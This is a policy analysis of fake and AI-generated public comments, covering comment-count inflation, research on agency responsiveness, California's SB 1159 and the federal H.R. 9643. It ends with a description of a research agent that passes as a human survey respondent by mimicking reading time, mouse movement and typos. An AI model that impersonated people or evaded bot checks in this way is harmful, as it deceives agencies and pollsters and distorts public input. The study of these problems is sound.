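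An independent blog post, Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), criticised the first news reports for relying on an analysis of only one side. It applied the same tests to both sides, using all 123,289 records. After names that appeared only overnight were removed, about 90,400 opponents and 9,100 supporters remained. A follow-up post, *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, removed every name that appeared more than once and again found a ratio of ten to one. As a cruder check, subtracting all 22,251 alleged duplicates from the more than 100,000 "con" entries reported by KUOW would still leave opponents far ahead of the fewer than 10,000 other entries.

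So duplicates do not explain the margin. The blog also argues that the "pro" side looks more suspicious, but this is less convincing. The argument rests on 934 "pro" entries that arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20. Of these, 807 had names that never appeared in the daytime. Only 13.6% of the overnight names did appear then, compared with about 86% of names drawn from all supporters in the blog's simulations. But most people sign in only once, and someone who does so at 2 a.m. has no reason to sign in again during the day. The overnight "con" names failed the same test every night, which suggests that the test is flawed.

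The blog also found no repeated names among the 934, though it expected about 60. It based that estimate on daytime repeats, which include both different people who share a name and people who submitted twice. Shared names should be rare in a group this small. By the blog's figures, Washington has about 800 John Smiths among 7.8 million residents, so a random group of 934 would include two of them about once in 230 tries. The absence of double submissions is more surprising, because the form gives no confirmation and people often submit again. Someone working through a prepared list would explain it, but the data cannot identify that person.

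The same possibility undermines the blog's main total, which counts as "legitimate" any unique name that appears at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. If an operator entered 50,000 different names during those hours, the total would include them all. The blog compares its method to a risk-limiting audit, in which election officials check a random sample of paper ballots, but no one has contacted a random sample of the people listed in the sign-ins. The House's chief clerk was investigating in February, and later coverage reports no result.

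Voters upheld the tax in November, with 58.1% of the votes counted on election night in favor of keeping it, OPB reported. If every sign-in was genuine and nobody changed their mind, that result and the sign-in margin together mean that opponents signed in at about 14 times the rate of supporters. In a third post, *The Signal They Chose to Ignore*, the Unmitigated Risk blogger had written that nobody had explained what could cause even a tenfold difference.

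Republicans were running an organised drive, which is one such mechanism. In 2025 they rallied residents against a property tax bill, and 42,865 of the 45,174 people who signed in without asking to speak opposed it, according to the Camas-Washougal Post-Record. The February total may therefore have come mostly from real people, with an unknown number of false names among them.

Claims about automation rest mainly on timing. Heather Weiner, a spokesperson for Invest in Washington Now, suggested to The Stranger that a bot was responsible, citing names entered in rapid succession and late at night. Entries a few seconds apart are normal when more than 120,000 arrive in about five days. A run of impersonated union leaders is harder to explain by volume, and Invest in Washington Now said that many of the confirmed impersonations came within seconds of each other. GeekWire noted that the page used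 a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to block automated programs. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, called the campaign apparently the first "driven by an artificial intelligence-backed system", but neither duplicates nor timing can distinguish such a system from a script.

### Names, text and agents

The evidence for false names, machine-written text and autonomous agents is very different, though press reports tend to combine them into one allegation. In the table, "strong" means that the people or companies involved have confirmed the allegation, "some" means that there are a few denials or consistent reports, and "weak" means that the allegation is inferred from marketing or timing.

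| Case | False names | Machine-written text | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | None | Strong: Weiss published the method | None: a fixed script filed the comments |
| South Coast | Some: three denials | Weak: the company sells AI tools but denies using them here | None |
| Bay Area | Some: ten denials | Weak: the platform advertises AI | None |
| North Carolina | Some: two failed replies | Weak: the platform offers AI | None |
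| Ohio | Some: reports of unauthorised or invented commenters | None | None |
| Objector | None | Strong: AI drafting is the product | Some: reported automatic filing |
| New Mexico | Strong for several of 22 comments, unresolved for the rest | None | None |
| Washington state | Strong for more than 100 entries, unknown beyond that | None: a sign-in needs no text | Weak: timing only |

The last column may understate the use of agents, because an agent working through a web browser can leave much the same server records as a script. Investigators would probably need the operator's own files or a witness to tell the two apart. The evidence for false names is better, largely because investigators can ask the people named whether they submitted the comments, and those people have no reason to protect the operator.

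### A test of ordinary dockets

Reporters look into campaigns that already seem suspicious, so their cases don't show how common machine-written comments are. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the institute's data, describes how the institute ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The proceedings covered the transition to internet-based telephone networks (61 comments) and satellite rules (83 comments).

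Pangram classed 131 of them, or 91%, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some sign of AI. In one of these, from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT, the opening sections on the company and its licensing arguments scored 4% or less on Pangram's scale, while a list of proposals about reporting satellite positions scored 79%. The institute infers that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for routine passages. That seems plausible, and the views would still be the company's own.

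The result is good evidence that AI had not taken over these two dockets, but it has little bearing on campaigns like the one in Los Angeles. Both proceedings attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which gain little from sending the FCC thousands of letters. An operator trying to simulate public support would choose a subject that interests more of the public. The institute also acknowledges that Pangram can mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse. Pangram examines only the text, so it should classify a human-written form letter sent under a stolen name as fully human, and it would have done the same with many of the fake net neutrality comments.

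## Whether the number of comments changes decisions

A campaign can fill a docket with false comments and still achieve nothing. The worry that agent blocs could swamp public decisions rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An operator can inflate the number of comments cheaply.
2. The inflated number reaches officials or the press.
3. The people who see it take it as a measure of public opinion.
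4. Officials decide differently as a result.

If any of these is false, the inflated count has no effect on the decision. There is very good evidence that inflating the count is cheap, but much less evidence that it changes what officials do.

### The counter on Regulations.gov

The easiest known way to inflate a federal comment count was to enter a false number on Regulations.gov, which required no AI. Commenters could say that an attached file represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added the whole figure to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), using a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness that had 310 comments on the morning of July 16. They submitted one comment and said it represented 999,999 entities, and by the next day the total had passed a million.

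They ran the test because they doubted a widely reported comment total on another docket. In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed giving political appointees the final say over federal grants, and the comment counter for the rule reached 496,606. Chemnick's *Trump grant rule sparks fears of politicized federal funding* (2026) and Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) both reported that the public had sent almost half a million comments. By October, OMB had posted 164,654 comments.

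Marcum and Haddad treat the posted comments as the true total. That may undercount the people involved, because the question on the form was presumably there so that groups could submit many people's comments in one file. A genuine petition with 300,000 signatures would have left much the same gap. A reader who replied to the July post, linking to research by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, described an audit of every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The audit found inflated claims only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. The reader suggests that established groups do not want to be caught lying to an agency they are trying to persuade.

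The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. On September 10 it relabelled the total to make clear that the number includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows more than a million.

A drawback of the change is that an organiser who uploads one letter with 40,000 signatures, as the Administrative Conference recommends, now adds only one to the total. Organisers who want a higher count have to send their supporters to the site individually, which the reader warned in their reply would make more work for officials. A dishonest operator must also file each comment separately, but AI agents can do that for little money.

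### How many comments a docket gets

Marcum and Paine analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, containing 19.77 million published comments. The mean is about 317 comments per docket, but a few very large dockets raise it. The same pattern appears in *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random. Nine drew between 0 and 129 comments, and the tenth, on religious exemptions from covering preventive health care, drew 11,050.

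Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The docket sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the share of dockets with more than x comments is proportional to x^(−α) for a constant α. If α were 1, for example, a tenth as many dockets would pass 10,000 comments as pass 1,000, and a hundredth as many would pass 100,000. A strict power law does not fit recent years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of docket size follows a bell curve, describes the tail about as well as a power law does.

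Dockets with very large numbers of comments have also become more common. Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The increase did not come from opening more dockets. It began long before chatbots, so it is poor evidence that AI is filling dockets. Some recent peaks have an obvious political cause. Earlier versions of OMB's grant rules and the Census Bureau's residency rules attracted few comments, but each docket passed 100,000 when the current administration proposed drastic changes.

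With twenty false comments, an operator could outnumber the real ones on six of the ten regulations in GAO's sample, but reporters are unlikely to write about a docket with fewer than forty comments. Dockets that attract reporters usually have thousands of genuine comments already, so changing the balance takes far more false ones.

With the old counter, anyone could turn an obscure docket into one of the largest in the country, which removed this trade-off. But a huge total did not guarantee attention. Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules that closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most rules, the two numbers were close. The exceptions included a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model, with 656,575 comments received and four posted, and a Copyright Office rule about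 paying royalties, with 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated these totals, and they do not mention any reporter or official who noticed them.

An agency can also have an innocent reason for posting far fewer comments than it receives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones, which probably explains most of the difference between the 121,798 comments it received on a recent water rule and the 2,095 it posted.

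### Comments are not votes

A federal agency would have a weak legal defense for a rule based only on the number of comments. Agencies have to explain their decisions and consider the relevant points that commenters raise, and a court can overturn a rule if the explanation is poor. A reporter, however, may understandably treat a large total as public opinion.

The leading case is *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1987. Environmentalists and industry had both challenged the EPA's rules on water pollution permits. The court asked whether the evidence before the agency supported the rule, and rejected the idea that the side with more comments wins a rulemaking. It upheld a ban on letting waste bypass treatment equipment except for essential maintenance or in emergencies, because the ban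 was a reasonable reading of the Clean Water Act. It struck down a ban on building new plants before the permit process was complete, because Congress had not given the EPA that power.

Stuart Shapiro, who heads the public policy school at Rutgers University, also says the comment process is "not a vote" in McKenzie's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Blocking OMB Grantmaking Rule* (2026). He says OMB could lawfully adopt the grants rule with few changes if it explains why it rejected the objections. Agencies may still look at the totals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quoted in Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, has written that a rough count of comments for and against may show how interested the public is, but that the bureau must decide on the facts and the law.

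Some legal scholars think agencies should give more weight to the number of comments. In *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), the law professor Nina Mendelson argues that large outpourings make rulemaking more democratic, because elections rarely settle the questions that agencies face. Mendelson also argues that agencies should not dismiss a comment for using an advocacy group's wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. This is a good defence of form letters, but Mendelson limits it to relevant, genuine comments. If agencies took this advice, operators would have more reason to fake comments, and agencies would need a reliable way to recognise the fakes.

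### What campaigns achieve at agencies

Large numbers of comments might sway the officials who write rules, whatever the law requires. In *Lost in the flood* (2022), Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns across 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. In its published responses, the EPA cited campaigns less often than it cited other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes that commenters requested, especially when the requests came from campaigns.

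Judge-Lord objects that this comparison treats parts of one lobbying effort as rivals. The Sierra Club's lawyers may file a long technical comment while its digital team collects form letters. If the EPA then changes the rule and cites only the technical comment, the letters may still have helped. Judge-Lord therefore took a random sample of rules and coded whether each coalition of groups got the outcome it wanted, but still found little evidence that campaigns directly increased a coalition's success.

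That result is not conclusive, because groups choose when to campaign. If they mobilise supporters mainly when they expect to lose, the difficulty of those cases could hide a real effect.

Other research finds agencies more responsive to comments, though not clearly to their number. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. They were most willing to clarify wording and less willing to change policy. But Shapiro selected rules by economic impact, so the figure does not show what effect more comments would have.

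Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* provides stronger evidence that public pressure can matter. It covers 42 million comments and about 25,000 draft and final policy documents from 40 agencies. Agencies were more likely to address environmental justice, the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities, when comments and petitions raised it. However, an agency can address a concern by adding a discussion of it without changing what the rule requires.

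None of these studies tested fake comments, but they still help estimate the effect such comments would have. A fake campaign that an agency doesn't detect should persuade its staff about as well as a real campaign of the same size. So if real campaigns seldom change the decisions of expert agencies, undetected fake ones should seldom do so either.

### Elected politicians

Legislators have more freedom than agencies to base decisions on how many people object. Voting against a bill because thousands of constituents dislike it is part of a legislator's job, but an agency that gave this as its only reason for a decision would probably lose in court. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups ran pressure campaigns, and that coalitions with support from more legislators were more successful. The number of comments could therefore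 influence an agency through Congress, even if the agency's staff ignored it. Public interest groups run most of these campaigns, but they benefit less than this might suggest because legislators disproportionately support business coalitions.

Opponents of the grants rule did find help in Congress. On August 7, Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, told the Senate that the rule had drawn "nearly 500,000 comments", the vast majority of them opposed, and that she could not recall a proposed rule with so many negative comments. Early the next morning, McKenzie reports, the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a temporary spending bill that blocked OMB from finalising the rule. The House agreed by 370 to 48, and the president signed the bill on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

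A senior politician cited a dubious total on the Senate floor as evidence of public opinion, three weeks after Marcum and Haddad had shown how easily anyone could inflate it. The inflation is much less likely to have changed the result. On July 6, a week before the comment period closed, Collins had asked OMB to withdraw several sections of the rule, and every Senate Democrat wanted OMB to withdraw all of it. The bill also kept the government open, which gave senators another reason to vote for it.

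The posted comments would have supported much the same speech. A total of 164,654 is still very high for a federal rule. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, found that 94% of the roughly 51,000 comments posted by mid-July opposed the rule and only 16% were form letters. Congress's block expires on December 11, and in mid-November Congress still had to decide whether to extend it, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

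Inflated comment counts probably matter more where officials have little other evidence of what people think. A regional board that usually hears from fewer than ten people may have no idea whether 20,000 emails are normal. That makes the South Coast vote a plausible case of influence, though the board was under other pressures too. Washington's legislators, who had party positions and their own knowledge of their districts to guide them, passed their income tax despite the sign-ins against it.

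### Extra work for agencies

A large number of comments can hamper an agency even if nobody believes the total. Staff have to find the distinct arguments, because a court could strike down the rule if the agency overlooks a serious objection. Identical letters are quick to handle. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Biden, wrote in 2024 that a deduplication tool had reduced 300,000 comments on one rule to 30,000 distinct ones. If AI had reworded all 300,000 so that the tool could not group them, staff spending a minute on each would have needed 5,000 hours instead of 500.

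Staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. They cited two proposals that drew many comments. One, on digital asset transactions, has 44,821 posted comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. The other, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, has 29,989, after interest groups gave their members templates.

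The IRS owns software that groups near-duplicate comments, but had used it for only about five regulations, partly because setting it up could take longer than sorting the comments by hand. The agency had no way to identify AI-written comments and no policy on them. An AI tool that grouped comments by meaning might help, but IRS lawyers said they would first have to assess whether such analysis met the agency's legal obligations.

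GAO concluded that the IRS risks being unprepared for larger campaigns. But officials said they had enough staff at the time, so the volume of comments did not substantially change the timetable for either regulation. This is good evidence that the comments created extra work but little evidence that they caused delay, although a docket ten times as large might. Treasury rejected GAO's recommendation to write a policy on mass and AI-assisted comments, saying that its existing guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

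The Administrative Conference issued its advice on computer-generated comments in 2021, before most people had access to AI writing tools. Marcum and Paine note that in October 2026 it asked for public input on how agencies process comments.

Any delay would help those who prefer the existing rules. Opponents of the grants rule therefore have reason to welcome a slow review. Representative Rosa DeLauro, one of the most prominent opponents, said the Senate bill would force OMB "to continue reviewing the half-million comments", according to Scientific American. An operator who expects to lose the argument might find a year's delay worth the cost of generating comments.

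### Distrust of real commenters

False comments can also make officials doubt genuine ones. GAO found that some people who commented on the digital asset rule complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the IRS and would make their own concerns harder to hear. An official who dislikes the public's views can cite the possibility of bots as a reason to disregard everyone, without showing that any particular comment is false. In Washington state, for example, suspicion fell on the whole "con" total, although duplicates could not explain its margin.

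Honest scepticism about comment totals can also go too far. In July, Marcum and Haddad estimated that the true total for the grants rule was close to the roughly 50,000 comments then posted. OMB later posted more than three times as many. Marcum and Haddad were right about the counter and used the higher figure in October, but an official who had relied on their July estimate would have disregarded more than 100,000 comments.

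An operator could exploit this by submitting crude fake comments that support the opposing side and waiting for someone to expose them. None of the investigations into the campaigns described earlier found an operator doing so, but motives are hard to establish even when investigators can trace the comments.

Nobody appears to have measured how often distrust of comments changes a decision, and the evidence is mostly complaints and anecdotes. The law provides some protection against this at agencies. IRS officials told GAO that they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it, so they cannot dismiss a sound objection because a bot may have sent it. Legislators have no such duty and can stop reading the emails they receive if they suspect that most are fake.

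## Who counts as a participant when software writes and submits

An official who wants to set aside fake comments first needs to decide what counts as a real one. This is easy when a resident writes, signs and mails a letter, because one person has done everything. With an AI agent, the resident may contribute only a sentence of instruction. Lawmakers in California and Congress have tried to settle how much a human must do, and they have chosen different tests.

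### Composing, authorising and signing

Anyone judging a submission can ask who composed it, who authorised it (decided that it should be submitted on their own behalf) and whose name it bears. The three answers often differ.

| Submission | Composed by | Authorised by | Name on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member sends a union's form letter | Union staff | The member | The member's |
| A resident asks a chatbot for an objection, agrees with it and sends it | A language model | The resident | The resident's |
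| A contractor puts a prewritten comment under names from a stolen database | A person | Nobody named in it | Real people's, without consent |
| An employee reports their employer under an alias | The employee | The employee | An invented one |

The contractor's comments would pass both a ban on machine-written text and a real-name requirement, although nobody named in them agreed to anything. The ban would exclude the resident, and the name requirement would exclude the employee, even though both meant what they sent.

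When counting supporters, it matters most whether each person authorised the submission. Names are useful mainly for checking this, as when staff in Los Angeles contacted people whose names appeared on emails about gas appliances. Who counts as the participant doesn't matter much when judging an argument, because a mistake in a draft rule is still a mistake if a chatbot found it.

People can also authorise a submission to different degrees. Someone may approve every word, approve a position and leave the wording to others, or give general permission and never see what is submitted. Charities already rely on general permission when they speak for their members, but a charity submits under its own name and is counted once. An agent with the same permission can file repeatedly under its user's name, and each submission can add one to the total.

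Even if all of these questions have satisfactory answers for a submission, it can still distort a count, because one person can write, authorise and sign forty comments.

### California's SB 1159

California's governor signed SB 1159, a bill by state senator Christopher Cabaldon, on September 30, 2026. It changes seven laws on public records, open meetings, state regulations, environmental review and coastal planning. These laws give a "person" or a "member of the public" rights such as requesting a document or commenting on a proposal. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), those terms no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Companies and associations keep their rights.

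The definition may change very little. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), that no agency was treating AI as a person, so the effect was unclear. An agent that files a comment normally does so for a person or company with a right to comment. Officials still have to work out whether that person used a tool to comment or the software acted without being asked to speak for them.

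Two other provisions address this more directly. One allows people to use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The other prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a human appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. California already had a law against deceptive bots, but it covered only sales and elections.

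The ban rightly forbids inventing or impersonating participants while leaving honest help with writing alone. However, the section containing it states no penalty, and the ban applies only if someone uses AI. A contractor who used an ordinary script to submit one human-written letter under ten thousand stolen names would not break it, though other laws on impersonation might apply.

### Supporters and opponents

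Cabaldon argued that AI agents could bury agencies in comments, petitions and records requests, and could impersonate people in video meetings. The state Senate had passed the bill 38 to 0. Its supporters included about twenty cities, counties and associations of local governments or their officials, the Bay Area air district, and the pro-housing group California YIMBY.

Their case is most persuasive for records requests. An agency has ten days to determine whether a request covers documents it must disclose, so every automated request takes staff time, whether or not anyone mistakes it for public opinion. The evidence about comments was weaker. A coalition of cities and counties told the committee that a consultant had used AI to generate 20,000 emails to the South Coast air district, and that "many" of the supposed senders knew nothing about them. The Los Angeles Times had reported that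 at least three people told the district they knew nothing about the emails, and the company that sent them denies using AI to write them.

The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, opposed the bill and asked how officials would decide who was human. The bill contained no criteria, and both groups thought officials could only decide correctly by prying into people's lives. California's open-meetings law for local government, the Brown Act, lets people comment under an alias or without giving an address. The Coalition also feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then refuse their records request or omit their comment from the record.

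The groups also defended ordinary uses of AI. A researcher who wants to know how many California agencies follow some practice has to send nearly the same request to all of them, and an AI tool can draft and file the requests. Both groups added that agencies could already ask people to narrow requests that were too broad or burdensome.

All of these objections predate the committee's amendments, which added the clause on people's own use of AI and the ban on faking participation. The clause addresses much of the worry about ordinary help, because it clearly allows a resident to have an agent draft and file a comment. It helps the researcher less, since several hundred requests in a week may not look like ordinary participation by one person.

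Oddly, the clause also preserves a freedom that the surrounding text, which mostly defines terms, never takes away. So it is unclear what happens to someone who exceeds the ordinary volume of requests. An agency might argue that the extra requests came from software and need no answer, and a court would then have to decide.

The ban on faking participation partly addresses the complaint that the bill did little about fraud. But the amendments did not resolve the central objection. The sections on records and rulemaking contain no standard of proof and no right of appeal for a person whom an agency mistakes for a machine. The law's official summary mentions no change to the right to use an alias, so that right appears to survive, though using an alias also makes it harder for people to prove they exist.

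Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to look for AI, but it will seldom help with written comments. According to the committee, a separate law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large AI providers to offer these tools, which recognise audio, images and video made by the provider's own systems. One might detect a synthetic face at an online hearing. Even a perfect text detector would show only that AI had written a comment, which SB 1159 allows.

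### The federal bill

The Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643), a bill in Congress, would require agencies to check, "to the greatest extent possible" and at the time of submission, whether a human being submitted each electronic comment. Because the check covers only the act of submission, someone who pastes in a chatbot's text would pass, and so would someone who types in a stranger's name.

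The House Oversight Committee's staff memo, *Committee Business Meeting* (2026), describes this as a duty to verify *that* a human submitted the comment. The bill's wording is weaker, since it requires agencies to verify *whether* a human did so and does not tell them what to do with a comment that fails the check.

Its sponsor is Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana. His office argues in a statement that floods of computer-generated comments dilute the views of real people and create a false sense of public opinion. A GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) commentary on the 2024 version raised another concern, that such floods make it harder for agencies to find new information from people a rule affects.

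Higgins told colleagues that the work began before AI, after repetitive comments turned up from false profiles, including one man using many email addresses, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The human check would not stop that man, because he is a human submitting each comment himself.

The bill's disclosure rules apply mostly to agencies, which would have to label mass comments. The bill defines these as large organised batches of identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments, which it would then have to publish. A comment counts as computer-generated if software rather than a person primarily produced its substance. Nobody would have to label computer-generated comments, and commenters would not have to disclose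 that they had used AI.

That restraint makes sense while agencies have no dependable way to recognise machine-written text. The bill would have GAO recommend one within two years, up to a year after agencies had to adopt their policies. The bill also expressly leaves agencies' consideration of mass comments unchanged, but has no such provision for computer-generated ones. A resident who asks a chatbot for help might therefore have less protection than a neighbour who signs a form letter, though agencies would still have to answer any serious point that either raised.

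As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment if they also displayed the number received. The committee chair's replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), drops both the option and the requirement to display the number. The committee approved an amended bill, apparently with this text. Under it, an agency that already posts samples, as the EPA does, would have no new duty to disclose how many copies it received.

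### From a voice vote to a party-line vote

The 2024 version, H.R. 7528, had support from both parties. The House Oversight Committee approved it 31 to 9. The committee's *Roll Call* (2024) lists only 26 Republican members, so at least five Democrats must have voted for it. The full House passed it by voice vote that May. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it in the debate, which is printed in the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). He liked the option to post samples because agencies would still have to show how many people had sent each one.

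The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee then approved an amended version 9 to 0 (*Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Record*, 2024). The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on December 17, 2024, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

On July 22, 2026, the House committee approved the new bill 24 to 19. Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats cast all the votes against, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1. Higgins said that the wording had changed to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill".

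Neither Legis1 nor the committee's account of the meeting gives the Democrats' reasons. The duty to check for a human cannot explain the change by itself, because its wording is unchanged from the version Raskin supported. Two guesses are that Democrats objected to losing the displayed count, or that they did not trust the current White House budget office to write the guidance agencies would have to follow.

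The committee vote is the latest action recorded in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Other bills were also moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If H.R. 9643 does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Anonymity and access

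H.R. 9643 does not require commenters to prove who they are, but checking that they are human can easily lead to identifying them. A website could set a puzzle, send a code to a phone or require a government login. A puzzle reveals almost nothing about the visitor, but a capable agent may solve it. A government login is much harder to fake and tells the agency exactly who is commenting. The bill leaves the choice to the budget office and the agencies and sets no limit on what they may collect or keep. A credential that proves its holder is a distinct human without naming them might ease the conflict between screening out agents and protecting commenters' privacy.

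Identity checks deter people who have something to fear, such as a tenant complaining about a landlord. Extra steps deter others, including people with disabilities, poor internet connections or little time. A well-funded operator may get past either obstacle more easily than these people can.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised the access problem when the Trump administration closed a tool that let organisations collect members' comments on their own web pages and pass them to Regulations.gov. Without the tool, members have to use the official site, which Public Citizen says is difficult to navigate but familiar to corporate lobbyists.

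That tool also shows a gap in the federal bill. A human pressed a button on one website, and software delivered the comment to another. An agency that accepted only comments submitted by a human on its own form would turn away willing members. But if it took the organisation's word, it would be relying on the sort of assurance that lead generators gave in the net neutrality campaign.

These objections are much stronger when an agency wants information than when it wants a count. An inspector can check a pipe for leaks regardless of who reported it. But before announcing that 20,000 residents oppose a rule, an agency needs some reason to think that 20,000 different people objected and that they are residents.

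### Five hard cases

Suppose someone who cannot use a keyboard dictates an objection, and an agent types it into the form and submits it. The person composed and authorised the comment, and it bears their name. SB 1159 plainly permits this, because its clause on people's own use of AI mentions assistive technology. H.R. 9643 has no such clause and does not define "submitted". Higgins told the House in 2024 that comments should come from "a real person, not an automated program", but this comment involves both. In practice, whether it gets through might depend on the website's design, because a form that blocks automated browsers would block the comment whatever Congress had intended.

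The same person might say only, "I can't get my wheelchair onto the new buses," and let the agent turn that into two pages about accessibility standards. The result in California would not change. Under the federal bill, the comment might now count as computer-generated, depending on whether its "substance" is the complaint or the argument the agent built around it.

A resident who uses AI to send forty different comments on one rule, all under the same real name, deceives nobody about who is speaking. Forty is probably more than ordinary participation under California law, which sets no number. But forty comments on forty agenda items over a year might be normal for the regulars who, according to Oakland Privacy, have been dealing with city clerks for years. The federal check would pass every comment the resident submitted by hand, and none would be labeled a mass comment, because that label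 requires different signatories.

If the resident invented forty names, California's ban would apply as long as AI helped create the false impression. The federal check would still detect a human all forty times. The agency would label the comments only if it noticed that they were substantively identical, so an operator who varied the arguments as well as the wording could avoid the label.

The two texts conflict most clearly over standing instructions. A cyclist might, for example, tell an agent to object whenever the city or a federal agency proposes removing a bike lane. Eight months later, the agent finds a proposal and writes and files an objection while the cyclist is asleep. The cyclist authorised the position but has never seen this comment, and may not know that the plan replaces the lane with a better one. California would probably allow a few such filings a year, but not an agent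 that objected to every project in the county. On the most natural reading of H.R. 9643, even one filing fails, because no human submitted it. The agent could instead ask the cyclist to read the draft and press "send". That takes a minute and, if the cyclist reads the draft, turns a general permission into a specific one.

SB 1159's clause protecting the use of AI covers only a "natural person", meaning a human, which leaves a company's use of an agent less certain. The company is still a person under the public records law, and filing in its own name does not falsely imply that a human took part. The better reading is that a company may use software as it uses employees, since nothing in the law forbids it, but an agency that wanted to refuse a request could cite the omission. The federal bill would probably require an employee to submit the comment, which is a small burden for a company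 that comments rarely.

The last case is an engineer who knows that a factory falsifies its emissions records. The engineer writes anonymously to a regulator and has a chatbot reword the letter so that the employer will not recognise the style. California permits this because a real person sent the information, and only once. But a suspicious official might discard the letter because its prose is machine-written and there is nobody to call. Under H.R. 9643, the engineer's safety would depend on how the sender is checked. A puzzle would leave little trace, but a phone code or government login would create a record linking the engineer to the letter, and the employer might try to obtain it.

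## AI respondents in online polls and surveys

Unlike agencies, which accept comments from anyone, pollsters can choose whom to ask. How well this keeps AI agents out depends on how pollsters find respondents.

### Three ways to find respondents

Anyone with the public link to an open web poll can answer it, often more than once, so an operator of AI agents needs only the link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey that researchers advertised through clinics and social media, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

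An opt-in panel is a list of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. A company invites some of them to each survey, screens out bad answers, and weights the rest so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. A fake respondent needs an account, an invitation and answers that pass the screening. Some panels require little more than an email address to sign up, so one operator may hold many accounts.

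Probability samples are chosen at random, so volunteers cannot join. The Pew Research Center, for example, draws from a list of US home addresses and recruits by post. A panellist who let a chatbot answer would add only one false response to each survey. According to Pew's *Q&A* on AI and polling, its panellists take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. In a hypothetical case on opt-in panels, five bot accounts that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day would make $30,000 a month, though a limit on how many surveys each member can take would cut that income sharply.

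### Westwood's synthetic respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) is the best-known demonstration that AI can pass as a survey respondent. Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist, built an agent from an interface program and a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini. The interface program reads each survey page, transcribes any audio and describes any images. It then sends the model the question, a persona (age, gender, race, education, income, state and party) and the persona's earlier answers. A prompt of about 500 words tells the model to answer as that person would. The interface program waits for a realistic reading time before entering the answer, moving the mouse like a human and typing letter by letter with occasional typos.

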